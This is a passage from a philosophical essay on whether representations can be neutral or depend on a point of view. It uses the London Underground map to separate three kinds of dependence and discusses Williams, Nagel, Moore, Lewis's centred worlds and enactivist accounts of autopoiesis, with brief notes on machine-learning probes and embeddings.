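# Neutral picture or relation to the world: perspectival and embodied views of representation, and what they imply for AI models

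## What a representation is, and three ways it can depend on a point of view

In philosophy and cognitive science, a representation is a state of a system that stands for something and can be correct or incorrect. Beliefs are representations, and so are photographs, road maps and, on most accounts, some patterns of brain activity. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a mind could hold a neutral picture of the world, one whose content and correctness do not depend on who holds it, where they are or what they need. Defenders of perspectival and embodied views think that much of what a creature represents makes sense only relative to its body, position or purposes, and some of them doubt that "representation" is the right word for what minds do. The dispute now extends to language models and other AI programs, because engineers routinely describe their internal states as representations.

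### Vehicle, content and error

Aristotle compared the senses to wax, which takes the imprint of a signet ring but none of its iron or gold. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes much the same strategy in current research. Scientists look for a part of a system that tracks something outside it, then explain the system's behavior toward that thing by how the system uses the part that stands in for it. For example, a pedestrian who sees a taxi approaching can step back or hail it, and the usual explanation is that some state inside her has the approaching taxi as its content.

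The vehicle of a representation is the physical or computational state that does the representing. The content is what that state conveys about its subject matter, and it sets a condition for accuracy. The representation is accurate, or veridical, if things are as it represents them. Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* illustrates the difference between vehicle and content with a machine that adds. One physical state of the machine stands for 2 and another for 3, and together they cause it to enter a state that stands for 5. The causes and effects are all physical states, which an interpretation maps onto numbers. An abacus and a pocket calculator can both represent 5 even though they have almost nothing physical in common.

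Most theorists think a state must do more than reliably correlate with something to represent it. The number of rings in a tree stump correlates with the tree's age, and a forester can count the rings to learn the age, but nothing in the tree uses them. Many philosophers conclude that a representation needs a consumer, meaning a mechanism or person that uses it.

Theories that build content out of causes or correlations have more trouble with error. Suppose that a state represents whatever causes it, and that a red wall in ordinary light and a white wall under a hidden red bulb both cause the same state in a viewer. The state would then mean "a red wall, or a white wall in red light". It would be correct both times, which is absurd, because a viewer who takes the white wall for a red one has made a mistake. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem, and any such theory has to say which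 causes determine a state's content and which produce errors.

### Terms from machine learning

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds them up, and passes a result to the next layer. During training, an algorithm repeatedly changes the weights to improve the network's score on a training objective, a numerical measure of how well it performs some task. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) explain that developers first train the systems behind chatbots to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, then train them further on examples of good answers and on human rankings of their responses.

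An embedding is the list of numbers that a network assigns to an input, so that inputs can be compared by distance. A network trained on ordinary English usually places "tram" closer to "bus" than to "butter".

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that rates the result. The algorithm then makes actions that led to higher reward more likely. Nobody needs to tell the agent which action was right, whereas in next-word prediction the text supplies the right answer every time.

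A world model is an internal model that predicts how the environment changes, often in response to actions. A chess program that can work out how the board would look after each possible move has a world model of chess. But usage of the term varies a good deal. Millière and Buckner also discuss a more minimal notion, which requires only that some internal structure mirror the relations among things in the environment and that the system's success depend on this match.

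Machine learning engineers use "representation" in a looser sense, for any internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation (Landau and Keren, 2026, *The Concept of Representation in ML*). Landau and Keren find this sense useful, and object only when researchers slide from it to claims about what a model's states are about.

A simple example from Millière and Buckner shows the gap between the two senses. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", a language model should continue with "are", not "is". To find out whether it represents the subject as plural, researchers first train a small classifier, or probe, to read singular or plural off the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is there. They then remove that information and check whether the verbs go wrong, which shows whether the network was using it. A state could pass both tests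 and still be a mere link in a causal chain, because neither test settles what would make the state mistaken. Settling that requires an account of what the state is supposed to track, which theorists usually look for in the history of selection or training that produced the state.

### A transport map and three kinds of dependence

The map of the London Underground shows how a representation can depend on a point of view. Its basic design comes from Harry Beck's 1933 diagram, which drew the network in horizontal, vertical and diagonal lines. Roberts, writing for the design's ninetieth anniversary, notes that it still follows the same rules. The philosopher Miriam Solomon (2012) calls such a map partial because it shows how stations connect but not how far apart they are. Transport for London also has a geographically correct version, which it disclosed after a freedom of information request.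 Quartz's *Do you want your subway map to look pretty* describes that version as accurate but disorienting, with the Northern Line appearing as a twisted mess.

Beck's diagram is an example of selective dependence, in which a system's needs or tasks determine which features of the world it represents, though it may represent those features accurately. Passengers need to know the order of stops and where to change trains, but not where the tunnels bend.

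To decide whether the map is false, a reader has to apply its conventions to find out what it asserts, and only then can judge whether those assertions are accurate (Understanding Society, *Maps, narratives, and abstraction*, 2008). The Underground map's conventions give meaning to the order of stations along a line but not to the length of line between them. If the printer swapped two stations, the map would be wrong regardless of any passenger's interests.

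Scientific instruments are also selective. A CAT scan uses X-rays to show the brain's structure, while a PET scan uses gamma rays to show its activity, and researchers choose between them depending on what they want to know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* reports the philosopher Sandra Mitchell's view that such selective models give "accurate but partial knowledge", which scientists can combine.

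Kukla (2024), in *Maps and the Epistemic Risks of Visual Representation*, argues that values enter every map through the choice of what to include, how to group it and how to draw it, and that an accurate map can still mislead. The Mercator projection, for example, preserves direction because navigators needed it, but distorts relative size. Although it is accurate by its own conventions, generations of schoolchildren have wrongly learned from it that Greenland is about as big as Africa.

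The Underground map has a measurable effect of the same kind. In *Mind the map!*, Guo (2011) used London Underground data from 1998 to 2005 to model how passengers choose between routes, and found that distance on the map had twice the influence of actual travel time, even among the most experienced passengers. Passengers were evidently reading distances off a diagram that does not show them. Kukla treats the risk of such misreadings as part of mapmaking, since people make maps in order to communicate, and that seems fair. But the complaint that an accurate map misleads makes sense only if a map's accuracy is separate from its effect on readers. Interests can shape a representation, and even make it misleading, without making it false.

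A passenger who has memorised the whole map still cannot plan a journey if she does not know which station she is in. She needs a "you are here" mark or an equivalent. Such a mark provides egocentric content, which is specified relative to the subject, as in "to my left", "now" or "within my reach". Adding facts that are not specified relative to her does not supply this content. A note on the map that a woman in a green coat is at Bank station at noon would help her only if she knew that she was that woman and that it was noon.

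The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) discusses John Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads his own biography and a detailed description of the library, but however much he learns, he remains lost until he can say "I am Rudolf Lingens" and "this place is aisle five, floor six". In another of Perry's examples, a shopper follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find whoever has the torn bag. He already believes that the shopper with the torn bag is making a mess, but he stops and rearranges his cart only when he comes to believe that he himself is making it.

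Philosophers still argue about whether such beliefs need their own theory, but content of this kind can clearly be wrong. A poster with a "you are here" dot on Bank station is false if someone hangs it at Victoria.

Constitutive dependence is the claim that what is represented or experienced exists only as part of the relation between a creature and its surroundings. The map makes a modest version of this claim plausible. Among people who had never used maps, the sheet would be paper with coloured lines and would convey nothing about trains. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, holds that this is true of representations in general. Times Higher Education's *Book of the week* quotes him as saying that things represent only if someone uses, makes or takes them to do so. The reviewer's example is Francis Bacon's painting of Pope Innocent X after Velázquez, which one visitor may take as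 a portrait of the pope and another as a comment on Velázquez's painting.

These points concern only the map's content. The tunnels would still exist without any maps or passengers, so the full claim needs a different example. A flight of stairs at a station is an obstacle for a traveller in a wheelchair and a way out for most other people. The stairs have the same shape whoever uses them, but being an obstacle is a relation between the stairs and someone's body and aims. Anyone who asserts constitutive dependence in full has to say that what creatures perceive depends on them in the way the obstacle does, rather than existing independently of them as the concrete does.

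None of the three claims follows from another, though people often treat them as one. A wall map with no "you are here" dot omits what passengers don't need, but it is the same at every station, so selection does not imply egocentric content. Selection does not imply constitutive dependence either, because the stations were already in order along the tunnels before Beck chose to show that order and leave out the bends.

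Egocentric content does not require selection. David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world, including that one of them lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which god he is. A god who found out would add egocentric content to a description that already omitted nothing. Egocentric content does not imply constitutive dependence either. The thought "the exit is on my left" is relative to the person who has it, but the exit would be on that side of her body even if she never noticed it.

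Constitutive dependence can also occur without the other two kinds, as the stairs show. Anyone, anywhere, can state that the stairs are an obstacle for wheelchair users without using "I" or "here". A surveyor could in principle record every such relation for every kind of traveller, along with every other fact about the station, so the record would involve no selection.

The main schools of thought disagree about these claims. Those who seek a description of the world from no point of view, such as Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams, can accept that selective dependence and egocentric content are found throughout everyday perception. But they want their description to be free of both, and they reject constitutive dependence for the world it describes. Enactivists assert both constitutive and selective dependence because they start from sense-making, in which a creature treats its surroundings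 as good or bad for its continued existence. Use-based theorists assert selective dependence and hold that a state has content only through the job it does, but most of them think the things it represents exist whether or not anyone represents them.

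## Accounts that aim at a description from no point of view

Nagel and Williams claim that a person can understand her own viewpoint as one item in a larger world, and can describe that world in terms that belong to no one's viewpoint. A. W. Moore has tried to prove that such descriptions are possible. Some philosophers of science disagree and think that every description belongs to some conceptual scheme. There is also a puzzle about thinkers who know every neutral fact and still do not know who they are.

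### Williams and the absolute conception

Bernard Williams began his argument in *Descartes: The Project of Pure Enquiry* (1978) with the idea that knowledge is of "what there is anyway", a reality that exists independently of anyone who knows or perceives it. He then asked readers to consider two people, A and B, who both claim some knowledge of that reality, as an article in New Humanist explains.

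Two people in different places may describe what they see differently without either being wrong. Hilary Putnam, one of Williams's main critics, gives an optical example in his Gifford lecture *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*. Elmer looks down at Ermintrude from a hilltop. She looks tiny to him, and he looks tiny to her. The sizes and positions of their bodies, together with the laws of optics, explain both appearances.

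Williams thought that whenever two people know something about the same world, there must be a wider account that includes both of them and explains how each one's description relates to what is there. This account may have peculiarities of its own, such as mentioning colours, which only creatures with eyes like ours would mention. A still wider account is then needed to explain the talk of colours. Williams called the end point of this process the absolute conception of reality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes as a representation that includes and explains all other possible representations of the world.

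He saw a dilemma here. Someone who says only that the absolute conception is about whatever our descriptions describe has told us nothing about it. Someone who fills it in with current beliefs has just added one more description and has no independent way to check it. His way out was to describe how enquirers could approach it. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he proposed that people select those of their beliefs that depend as little as possible on their own perspective. Any investigators might arrive at the resulting conception, even if they were very unlike human beings, and the best explanation of their agreement would be that things really are that way. (Some machine-learning researchers make a parallel claim about neural networks, which they expect to converge on one model of reality.)

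This selection would keep mass and charge but leave out colours. Someone describing the world before there were observers might mention green grass, but Williams thought she would see on reflection that she was describing how the grass would have looked to a creature with human eyes. He still counted "grass is green" as knowledge, but as knowledge of how things are from a local perspective.

Williams's argument from A and B shows at most that any two viewpoints have some wider account that takes in both. It does not follow that a single account takes in all viewpoints. The process of widening might never end, just as there is no largest number because every number has a larger one.

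### Nagel and the incompleteness of objectivity

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel asks how a person can reconcile her capacity for detached thought about the world with being a particular person in it. He had worked out much of his answer in his Oxford lectures, *The Limits of Objectivity* (1979). For Nagel, objectivity is a method of understanding. A person steps back from her view of something and forms a new conception that is partly about her old view and its relation to the world.

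Physics grew out of this method in stages. People first noticed that things cause their perceptions by acting on their bodies. They then saw that the properties that cause perceptions also affect other things, and can exist when nobody perceives them, so their true nature need not resemble the way they look or feel. Finally, they tried to conceive of that nature without relying on how it appears to any kind of perceiver. A rational creature with none of our senses could in principle understand the resulting physics.

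But physics leaves out the perceptions themselves. Nagel thinks these are as real as anything else, and he looks for a kind of objectivity that suits them. He thinks it begins with how people ordinarily think about other minds. Each of us treats our own point of view as one among many, much as a geometer treats every point in space alike. People can go further and study the structure of a sense they lack by observing creatures that have it.

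Nagel thinks that even the best such account would be incomplete, because humans would still not know exactly how scrambled eggs taste to a cockroach. He finds it absurd to say that the taste is therefore unreal, so he concludes that not everything real is part of objective reality. He still recommends extending the objective account, just as mathematicians kept axiomatising after learning that their axioms could not capture everything.

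In *A Passion for the Beyond*, his London Review of Books review of Nagel's 1986 book, Williams found it unclear how the slogan that reality is not just objective reality expressed Nagel's thought. On Nagel's own account, objectivity is a style of understanding, not a way in which some things exist. The complaint matters because the cockroach example has two readings. It may show that the objective account leaves out some facts, or only that a reader who understood the whole account would still be unable to imagine the taste. The example clearly supports the second, weaker reading. The stronger reading also needs the premise that someone who learns what a taste is like learns a new fact, which many philosophers deny. David Lewis, for instance, thought that such a person gains an ability to imagine and recognise the taste.

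On either reading, Nagel does not think the world depends on its perceivers. The cockroach's experience exists only because the cockroach tastes things in a certain way, but it exists whether or not anyone else can conceive of it.

### Moore's argument

Moore's *Points of View* (1997) asks whether there can be absolute representations, or representations from no point of view. Jacobs and Read explain his definition in *Relationalism versus realism*. Integrating two representations means producing another that is true exactly when both of them are. Integrating them by simple addition means, roughly, doing this by joining them with "and". A representation is absolute if it can be integrated by simple addition with any other possible representation.

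"It is raining today", said truly on Monday, fails the test because someone may truly say "It is not raining today" on Tuesday, and the two sentences contradict each other when joined. "I am English" and "I am German" fail in the same way when different people say them. If the speakers replace "today" with dates and "I" with names, the sentences can be joined without contradiction. A true sentence about the mass of one electron would also pass, so an absolute representation can leave out nearly everything.

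Moore's argument runs roughly as follows. Premise 4 is a reconstruction of his last step.

1. Representations are of what is there anyway, and reality makes the true ones true.
2. If reality makes a representation true, it is possible in principle to produce another representation that reveals how.
3. The same reality does this in every case, so all these explanations can combine into a single conception of reality.
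4. A conception that explains the truths available from every point of view cannot itself be from one of those points of view.
5. Therefore an absolute representation of reality is possible.

The unity of reality, in premise 3, is meant to fill the gap that Williams left. Jerry Fodor summarizes the idea in his review of the book for the London Review of Books: true beliefs about one world must be consistent with each other, so it must be possible in principle to integrate them.

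Anyone who applies constitutive dependence to everything that can be represented will reject premise 1, and Moore admits that he reaches an impasse with them. His argument is therefore of limited use against the more radical enactivists, although it still works against those who believe in an independent world but deny that anyone could describe it neutrally.

Premise 2 does not require an explanation that conveys how an egg tastes to a cockroach, so Nagel's example does not count against it. A physiologist could explain how the chemistry of the egg and the insect's receptors make its response correct, without having any idea what the experience is like.

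Premise 4 is false as it stands, and the theory of relativity provides a counterexample. Suppose an observer on Earth measures two events as 5 years and 3 light years apart. A traveller who goes from one to the other at 60 per cent of the speed of light measures them as 4 years apart and in the same place. A physicist can describe everything in the Earth observer's terms, then use rules called the Lorentz transformations to work out why the traveller's measurements are correct too. Jacobs and Read point out that such an account is unified even though it is from one frame of reference.

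Moore can repair the argument in this case, because the transformations leave some quantities unchanged. If each observer squares the time and subtracts the square of the distance, the Earth observer gets 25 − 9 = 16 and the traveller gets 16 − 0 = 16. Physicists can restate the whole account using such quantities, which don't depend on the frame. The argument therefore needs the more modest premise that systematic rules connect the points of view and leave enough unchanged to support a description.

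It is not obvious that physics always supplies such rules. The usual expressions for the energy of a gravitational field do not transform properly between coordinate systems, so this energy seemed to have no absolute representation. Jacobs and Read (2025), in *Absolute representations and modern physics*, show that it has one in a suitable formulation.

Their other case is harder. In relational quantum mechanics, an interpretation due to the physicist Carlo Rovelli, a quantum state describes one system only relative to another. Suppose Alice measures a particle's spin and gets "up", and Bob then asks her for the result. In Rovelli's original version, Bob may correctly hear her say "down". Neither will ever discover the mismatch, because everything each observes later will fit what they observed before. No rule leads from Alice's facts to Bob's, and a third observer who tried to compare them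 would have only facts relative to herself.

Jacobs and Read conclude that supporters of this version cannot hold that one reality makes all true representations true. Emily Adlam and Rovelli have since added a rule that Bob's result will match Alice's record. This restores a common account, but Jacobs and Read argue that it brings back absolute quantum states. A committed relationalist could use their argument to conclude that premise 3 is false. But Rovelli's view is only one of several interpretations of the same experiments, so it gives no strong reason to reject Moore's premise. It does show that the premise is a substantive claim about the world, which physics could in principle overturn.

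### Marr on what vision is for

David Marr, a neuroscientist, brought a similar aim to the study of perception. In *Vision* (1982), he described seeing as finding out from images what is present in the world and where it is, and he treated this as an information-processing problem. The pattern of light on the retina depends on the shape of surfaces, their reflectance, the lighting and the position of the eye, and a visual system must separate these factors.

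Marr proposed that the visual system builds its description of objects in stages. It first makes a sketch of edges, bars and blobs in the image. From this and other cues, such as the differences between the two eyes' images, it works out the distance and slant of each visible surface. This description is still egocentric, since it specifies surfaces relative to the viewer. The last stage describes an object's shape relative to the object's own axes, so that a horse seen from the front and a horse seen from the side get the same description.

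Marr did not think that all animals see this way. In his account, the housefly's vision is much simpler. The fly prepares to land when the pattern in front of it expands fast enough, and it probably has no representation of a surface as such. Marr thought that some visual systems had evolved to represent more objective features of the world, which required larger brains and slower processing but made vision more flexible. A fly's landing trigger is useful only for landing, whereas a description of an object's shape helps an animal that wants to grasp it, hide behind it or recognise it next week from another side.

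Marr was also encouraged by studies of the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington's patients. Some patients with damage to the left side of the brain could perceive an object's shape correctly but could not name it or say what it was for. He inferred that the brain stores shape separately from use, and that vision can produce a description of an object's shape even when the person doesn't know its purpose.

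Later experiments count against the final stage of Marr's theory, at least as a general account of recognition. In 1992 Heinrich Bülthoff and Shimon Edelman taught people to recognise unfamiliar objects from certain angles, then tested them from other angles. People made more errors as the objects turned further from the learned views, which would be unexpected if they had stored a description independent of viewpoint. Marr's argument from flexibility does not depend on such a description, since an animal could store several views of an object and still represent its shape accurately. The argument assumes that accurate vision is an advantage, which the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman denies on evolutionary grounds. Even if Marr is right, human vision gives only a fairly accurate account of middle-sized objects, which is selective by Williams's standards.

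### Conceptual schemes and scientific perspectives

Williams promises that the absolute conception will explain how other conceptions are possible, and Putnam's best argument against him is that a conception containing only physical properties, such as mass and charge, could not do this. A scientist could use it to predict that people will make certain marks and noises. But to explain how these describe anything, she would need the notion of describing, which Williams himself doubted physics could supply. In *Reply to Bernard Williams' 'philosophy as a humanistic discipline'*, Putnam adds that Williams defines absoluteness partly in terms of convergence, which is also a semantic notion.

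In his lecture, Putnam describes how Williams retreated to the weaker claim that the absolute conception would help *us* to explain such things, though perhaps not alien investigators. Putnam wonders whether this makes the existence of an absolute conception a merely local opinion. That seems too quick, because an explanation can be useful only to us and still be true. But Putnam is right that a purely physical description would not contain the explanation Williams promised. To provide it, Williams would have to include facts about representation in the absolute conception or show how physical facts determine them. The objection does not apply to Moore's thesis, which does not restrict the description to physical vocabulary.

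Putnam's other argument, in *The Many Faces of Realism* (1987), is about counting. He imagines a world with three individuals, x, y and z. Someone who counts only individuals will say that it contains three objects. Some logicians hold that any two or more objects also make up a further object, their sum, and they will count seven: x, y, z, x+y, x+z, y+z and x+y+z. Putnam thinks that each answer is correct in its own scheme and that the world itself doesn't determine which one to give. He concludes that asking which objects exist makes no sense until someone has chosen a scheme.

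A defender of neutral description can reply that the schemes translate into each other. "x+y is red all over" is true in the seven-object scheme if and only if "x is red all over and y is red all over" is true in the three-object scheme. Someone who knows both schemes can predict every answer either side will give, and will find no further disagreement about x, y and z. Putnam would object that the translation does not settle what "object" really means. Perhaps it has no single meaning, in which case a neutral description should not include the number of objects without further explanation.

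Ronald Giere, in *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006), compares scientific theories to colour vision. Most people have three kinds of cone cell in the eye, while some have two and many birds have four. The response of each kind of cone is roughly the sum, across all wavelengths, of the light's intensity multiplied by that cone's sensitivity:

response = ∫ intensity(λ) × sensitivity(λ) dλ

The three kinds of cone in an ordinary human eye reduce an entire spectrum to three numbers. Lights with different spectra can therefore look identical to a person, while a bird with a fourth kind of cone can tell them apart. Giere thinks it would be silly to ask whether people or birds see the true colours, because colours come from an interaction between the surroundings and a certain kind of visual system. He thinks that instruments and theories also capture only some aspects of the world, each in its own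 way, so scientists can claim only that things are a certain way according to a particular theory or instrument.

The comparison is good, but it also shows how perspectives can fit together. The spectrum and the sensitivity curves are enough to calculate the responses of a person, a bird and a colour-blind man, but the three human numbers are not enough to recover the spectrum. The spectrum is therefore more than one description among others, because it explains why two lights match for one creature and not for another. Putnam's discussion of colour suggests that even "green" may be less parochial than Williams and Giere suppose. He cites the neurobiologist Jerome Lettvin, who found that the eye corrects for large changes in daylight and gives a good estimate of how surfaces reflect light.

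Giere replies that physicists never leave all perspectives behind, because they measure spectra with instruments and interpret them with theories. This is true of how they learn about spectra, but it doesn't follow that their claims are true only relative to a spectrometer. Votsis, in *Putting Realism in Perspectivism*, starts by assuming that the world exists independently of our conceptions, and treats whether we can say anything at least partly true about it as a separate question. Giere shares the assumption, and his argument doesn't show that we can't say anything partly true about such a world.

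Michela Massimi's *Perspectival Realism* (2022) is closer to the views it opposes. She holds that scientists always work from historically and culturally situated perspectives, but that they can use one perspective to assess claims made from another. Their models need not be partial copies of the same thing, and often help them explore what is possible. One of her cases is the atomic nucleus, which physicists have modelled both as a drop of liquid, in which the particles interact strongly, and as a set of shells, in which each particle moves almost independently. The liquid-drop model explains fission, while the shell model explains why nuclei with certain numbers of protons or neutrons are unusually stable. If both models were complete literal descriptions, they would contradict each other.

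Physicists went on to connect the models, however. They found that particles in a nucleus rarely scatter off each other, despite strong forces, because the states they would scatter into are already full. That explains why the shell model works as well as it does. Massimi can accept this, since she expects perspectives to bear on one another. Unlike Williams, she denies that the process must lead to a single privileged description.

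Whatever stays the same when people translate between perspectives has a good claim to be objective, but the strength of that claim depends on the range of perspectives they have compared. All human observers might share a mistake that no translation between their perspectives would reveal, which is presumably why Williams considered investigators very different from us. In practice nobody can consult such investigators, so scientists can show that a description is less perspectival than the ones it replaced, but not that it is absolute.

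### Knowing everything except who you are

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), John Perry asks whether a better description could replace the word "I". He describes a supermarket shopper who is making a mess without realising it. The shopper may come to believe that the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi is making a mess, but he will stop only if he also believes that he is that philosopher. Similarly, a professor may know all morning that the department meeting starts at noon, but he gets up only when he thinks that it starts now.

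In both cases the person might lack some neutral fact. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, rules out this possibility with an example of two gods who know every neutral fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which god he is.

Lewis started from a common view on which the content of a belief is the set of possible worlds where the belief is true, a possible world being a complete way things could be. On this view, to learn something is to rule out worlds. The view cannot describe what the gods don't know, because they have already ruled out every world except their own. The remedy is to use centred worlds, each of which is a triple (w, i, t) of a world, an individual in it and a time.

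In the gods' world w, at the present time t, the god T lives on the tallest mountain and the god C on the coldest. Each god has two possibilities left, (w, T, t) and (w, C, t). The content of the thought "I live on the tallest mountain" is the set of all triples of a world, an individual and a time in which the individual lives on that world's tallest mountain at that time. This set includes (w, T, t) but not (w, C, t). If T is evenly undecided, he gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. When he finds out who he is, the probability of (w, T, t) rises to 1 and that of (w, C, t) falls to 0, while the probability of w stays at 1.

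The time in the triple matters for cases like Lewis's insomniac, who knows he will spend a certain night awake and lies there wondering what time it is. He knows which world he is in and who he is, but he can't tell which of many triples that differ only in their times is his.

Someone might object that the gods do lack a neutral fact. There may be another world just like w except that the gods have traded places, and T does not know which of these worlds is his. Lewis replies that telling him would not help, because even if T knows that he lives in w, he might be living on either of two mountains there.

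Lewis adapts Perry's story of Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library, to show why this matters for action. Lingens has worked out that he is one of two lost amnesiacs. One is on the sixth floor at Stanford and needs to go down. The other is in the lower stacks of the Widener Library at Harvard and needs to go up.

| What the two men do | If Lingens is the man at Stanford | If Lingens is the man at Widener |
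|---|---|---|
| Both go down | He gets out | He stays lost |
| Stanford man goes down, Widener man goes up | He gets out | He gets out |
| Stanford man goes up, Widener man goes down | He stays lost | He stays lost |
| Both go up | He stays lost | He gets out |

Each row is a kind of world, and each column puts Lingens at a different centre. Suppose an infallible informant tells him that both men will go down. He now knows which row he is in, but still can't tell whether he will get out. That depends on the column, which he can't work out from neutral information about the two men unless he can connect that information to something he knows about himself, such as what he can see around him.

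Some philosophers doubt that this is a special problem. Dilip Ninan calls those who think it is "de se exceptionalists", from the Latin for "about oneself", and notes that sceptics can often use the exceptionalists' favourite cases. Somebody who wants to warn John Perry about his torn bag will also fail to act if he does not know that the bearded man in front of him is Perry, and that ignorance has nothing to do with "I". The case of the gods is harder to explain in this way, because they know every identity that can be stated in neutral terms. A sceptic can still say that contents are finer than sets of possible worlds, more like sentences, and that T has not yet had a particular thought. But that thought would have to be one that only T could use to locate himself, which is close to what Lewis wanted to establish.

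This refutes the claim that all knowledge is neutral, but it does not refute neutral description. Lewis discusses a madman, Heimson, who believes he is the philosopher David Hume. Lewis argues that Hume believed the same thing about himself, though Hume was right and Heimson is wrong. If so, whether the belief is correct depends on who holds it, and by definition it is not neutral. Yet an onlooker can explain the difference in neutral terms by saying that Hume was Hume and Heimson is not. In the same way, T's thought "I live on the tallest mountain" is true because T lives there, a fact both gods knew from the start.

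Lewis concluded that a map without a "you are here" dot is incomplete but does not distort the countryside. Torre's conclusion in *De Se Knowledge and the Possibility of an Omniscient Being* is consistent with this. He argues that, on Lewis's theory, another being can know what I know about myself in two senses, one of which is compatible with omniscience.

In his 1979 lectures, Nagel was more troubled by the fact that he was Thomas Nagel. He thought this fact had to be part of how things are, yet could not be part of a world with no centre. He proposed that each person contains an "objective self" that can conceive of the world from no point of view, and that "I am TN" locates this self in the world it conceives. Centred worlds make the objective self unnecessary. The word "I" in Nagel's thought picks out Thomas Nagel, and no further subject has to occupy him.

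Bas van Fraassen draws a stronger conclusion in *Scientific Representation* (2008). He argues that even when a map has an arrow marked "you are here", a traveller still has to judge that the arrow applies to her. Likewise, he says, a scientist can use a model for prediction only if she places herself and her instruments in relation to it. This is a persuasive account of how representations are used, but it fails as an argument against neutral content, because a traveller's mistake about her position does not make the map less accurate.

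An agent therefore has to add only a little to a neutral description, though she cannot act without the addition. It can involve desire as well as belief. Lewis supposes that his two gods look over their entire world, find it very good and want to live in exactly that world. Neither cares which god he is. If one of them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want something more without wanting the world to be any different.

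## Enactivism: how staying alive gives surroundings significance

Lewis assumed that his two gods could want things. Enactivists ask why anything matters to a creature at all, and they start from the fact that living things have to keep themselves going or die. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the term "enaction" in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism*, they defined cognition as the bringing forth of domains of significance through an organism's activity, as shaped by its past interactions with its environment. They meant this to replace Marr's aim for vision research. *Structural coupling and the bringing forth of worlds* quotes their statement that the enactive approach is not concerned with how "some perceiver-independent world is to be recovered".

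### The tick and its Umwelt

Much of this way of thinking goes back to the Estonian-German biologist Jakob von Uexküll. His best-known example, in *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men* (1934), is a female tick. She has no eyes, but her light-sensitive skin guides her to the tip of a twig. She waits there until she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off, then lets go. If she lands on something warm, she searches for a hairless spot and burrows in, but if it is cold, she has missed her prey and climbs back up. Experimenters found that she will drink any fluid through an artificial membrane if the fluid is at the right temperature.

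Von Uexküll called the world as it exists for one kind of animal its Umwelt, which consists of everything the animal perceives and does. In a later translation of the same book, *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, he compares the tick to a gourmet who picks only the raisins out of a cake, and describes an Umwelt as a piece cut out of the animal's surroundings. This is selective dependence, because the tick's needs explain why she responds to butyric acid and not to birdsong, but the acid is there whether or not a tick smells it.

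Uexküll also made the stronger claim that it is an illusion to think all living beings inhabit one world with one space and time. He held that when we pick out a tick's Umwelt from its surroundings, those surroundings are only our own human Umwelt. Feiten, in *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt*, takes him to mean that every creature's Umwelt has the same metaphysical status.

Part of von Uexküll's evidence was an experiment by the physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber. If the two points of a compass touch the back of someone's neck more than a centimetre apart, she feels two points. As the experimenter moves them down her back without changing the distance between them, they seem to get closer together until she feels only one. Von Uexküll concluded that places in the space of touch come from the subject. But the experiment is informative only because the experimenter knows the real distance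 hasn't changed. It shows that people can distinguish fewer places by touch on the back than on the neck, which is another example of selective dependence.

Von Uexküll said little about how anything could matter to a tick. Physiologists of his day found only sense organs, nerves and muscles in the animal, but he insisted that there was also an "operator" at work in every cell. The enactivists wanted to explain how an organism could be a subject without adding an operator.

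### Autopoiesis and precariousness

In the early 1970s Varela and his fellow Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana proposed that autopoiesis, or self-production, makes something a living individual. In *Patterns of Life*, Varela (1997) defines an autopoietic system as a network of processes that make and break down components. These components must continuously regenerate the network that produces them and make the system a distinct unit in the space where it exists. In a bacterium, chemical reactions produce the membrane, which holds the reacting molecules close enough together for the reactions to continue.

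Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe built a simple computer model of this in 1974. Two kinds of particle, substrates and a few catalysts, move at random on a grid. Catalysts turn substrates into a third kind, links, which can join into chains and eventually decay. Substrates pass easily through a chain, links rarely do, and catalysts cannot. In the simulations, a chain sometimes closed into a loop. Substrates could still get in, but links made inside mostly stayed there, so they could fill the gaps left by decayed links.

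The definition also covers some things that nobody would call alive. The Game of Life is a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three are. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports Randall Beer's finding that three patterns in this grid, the block, the blinker and the glider, meet Maturana and Varela's conditions.

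The simplest is the block, four squares in a two-by-two arrangement. Each has three neighbours that are on, so the block persists unchanged. If someone turns one square off, it still has exactly three neighbours that are on, so it comes back at the next step. If someone turns two squares off, the remaining two have only one such neighbour each, and the pattern vanishes. The block therefore maintains itself and can repair some damage, but it is hard to believe that anything matters to it.

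Enactivists add that living systems are precarious. Thompson (2011), in *Living Ways of Sense Making*, takes the idea from Ezequiel Di Paolo. A process is precarious if it would run down without the network it belongs to, even in otherwise identical physical conditions. When someone breaks open a cell, for example, its contents diffuse. The philosopher Hans Jonas had described the same predicament as "needful freedom". A cell is free to exchange all its matter and remain the same cell, but it must keep exchanging matter to survive. Jonas thought this divides events into those that favour the cell's continued existence and those that threaten it.

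Autopoiesis and precariousness concern what an organism is. They show that organisms depend on their surroundings, but not that what an organism perceives or represents depends on the organism in any of the three ways.

### Better and worse

In 2002 Andreas Weber and Varela argued that autopoiesis is enough to give organisms purposes. Di Paolo replied in 2005 that it gives them only an all-or-nothing norm. Every living system has viability limits, which bound the range of conditions in which it continues to exist. Autopoiesis distinguishes being inside these limits from being outside them, but it doesn't distinguish among the states inside.

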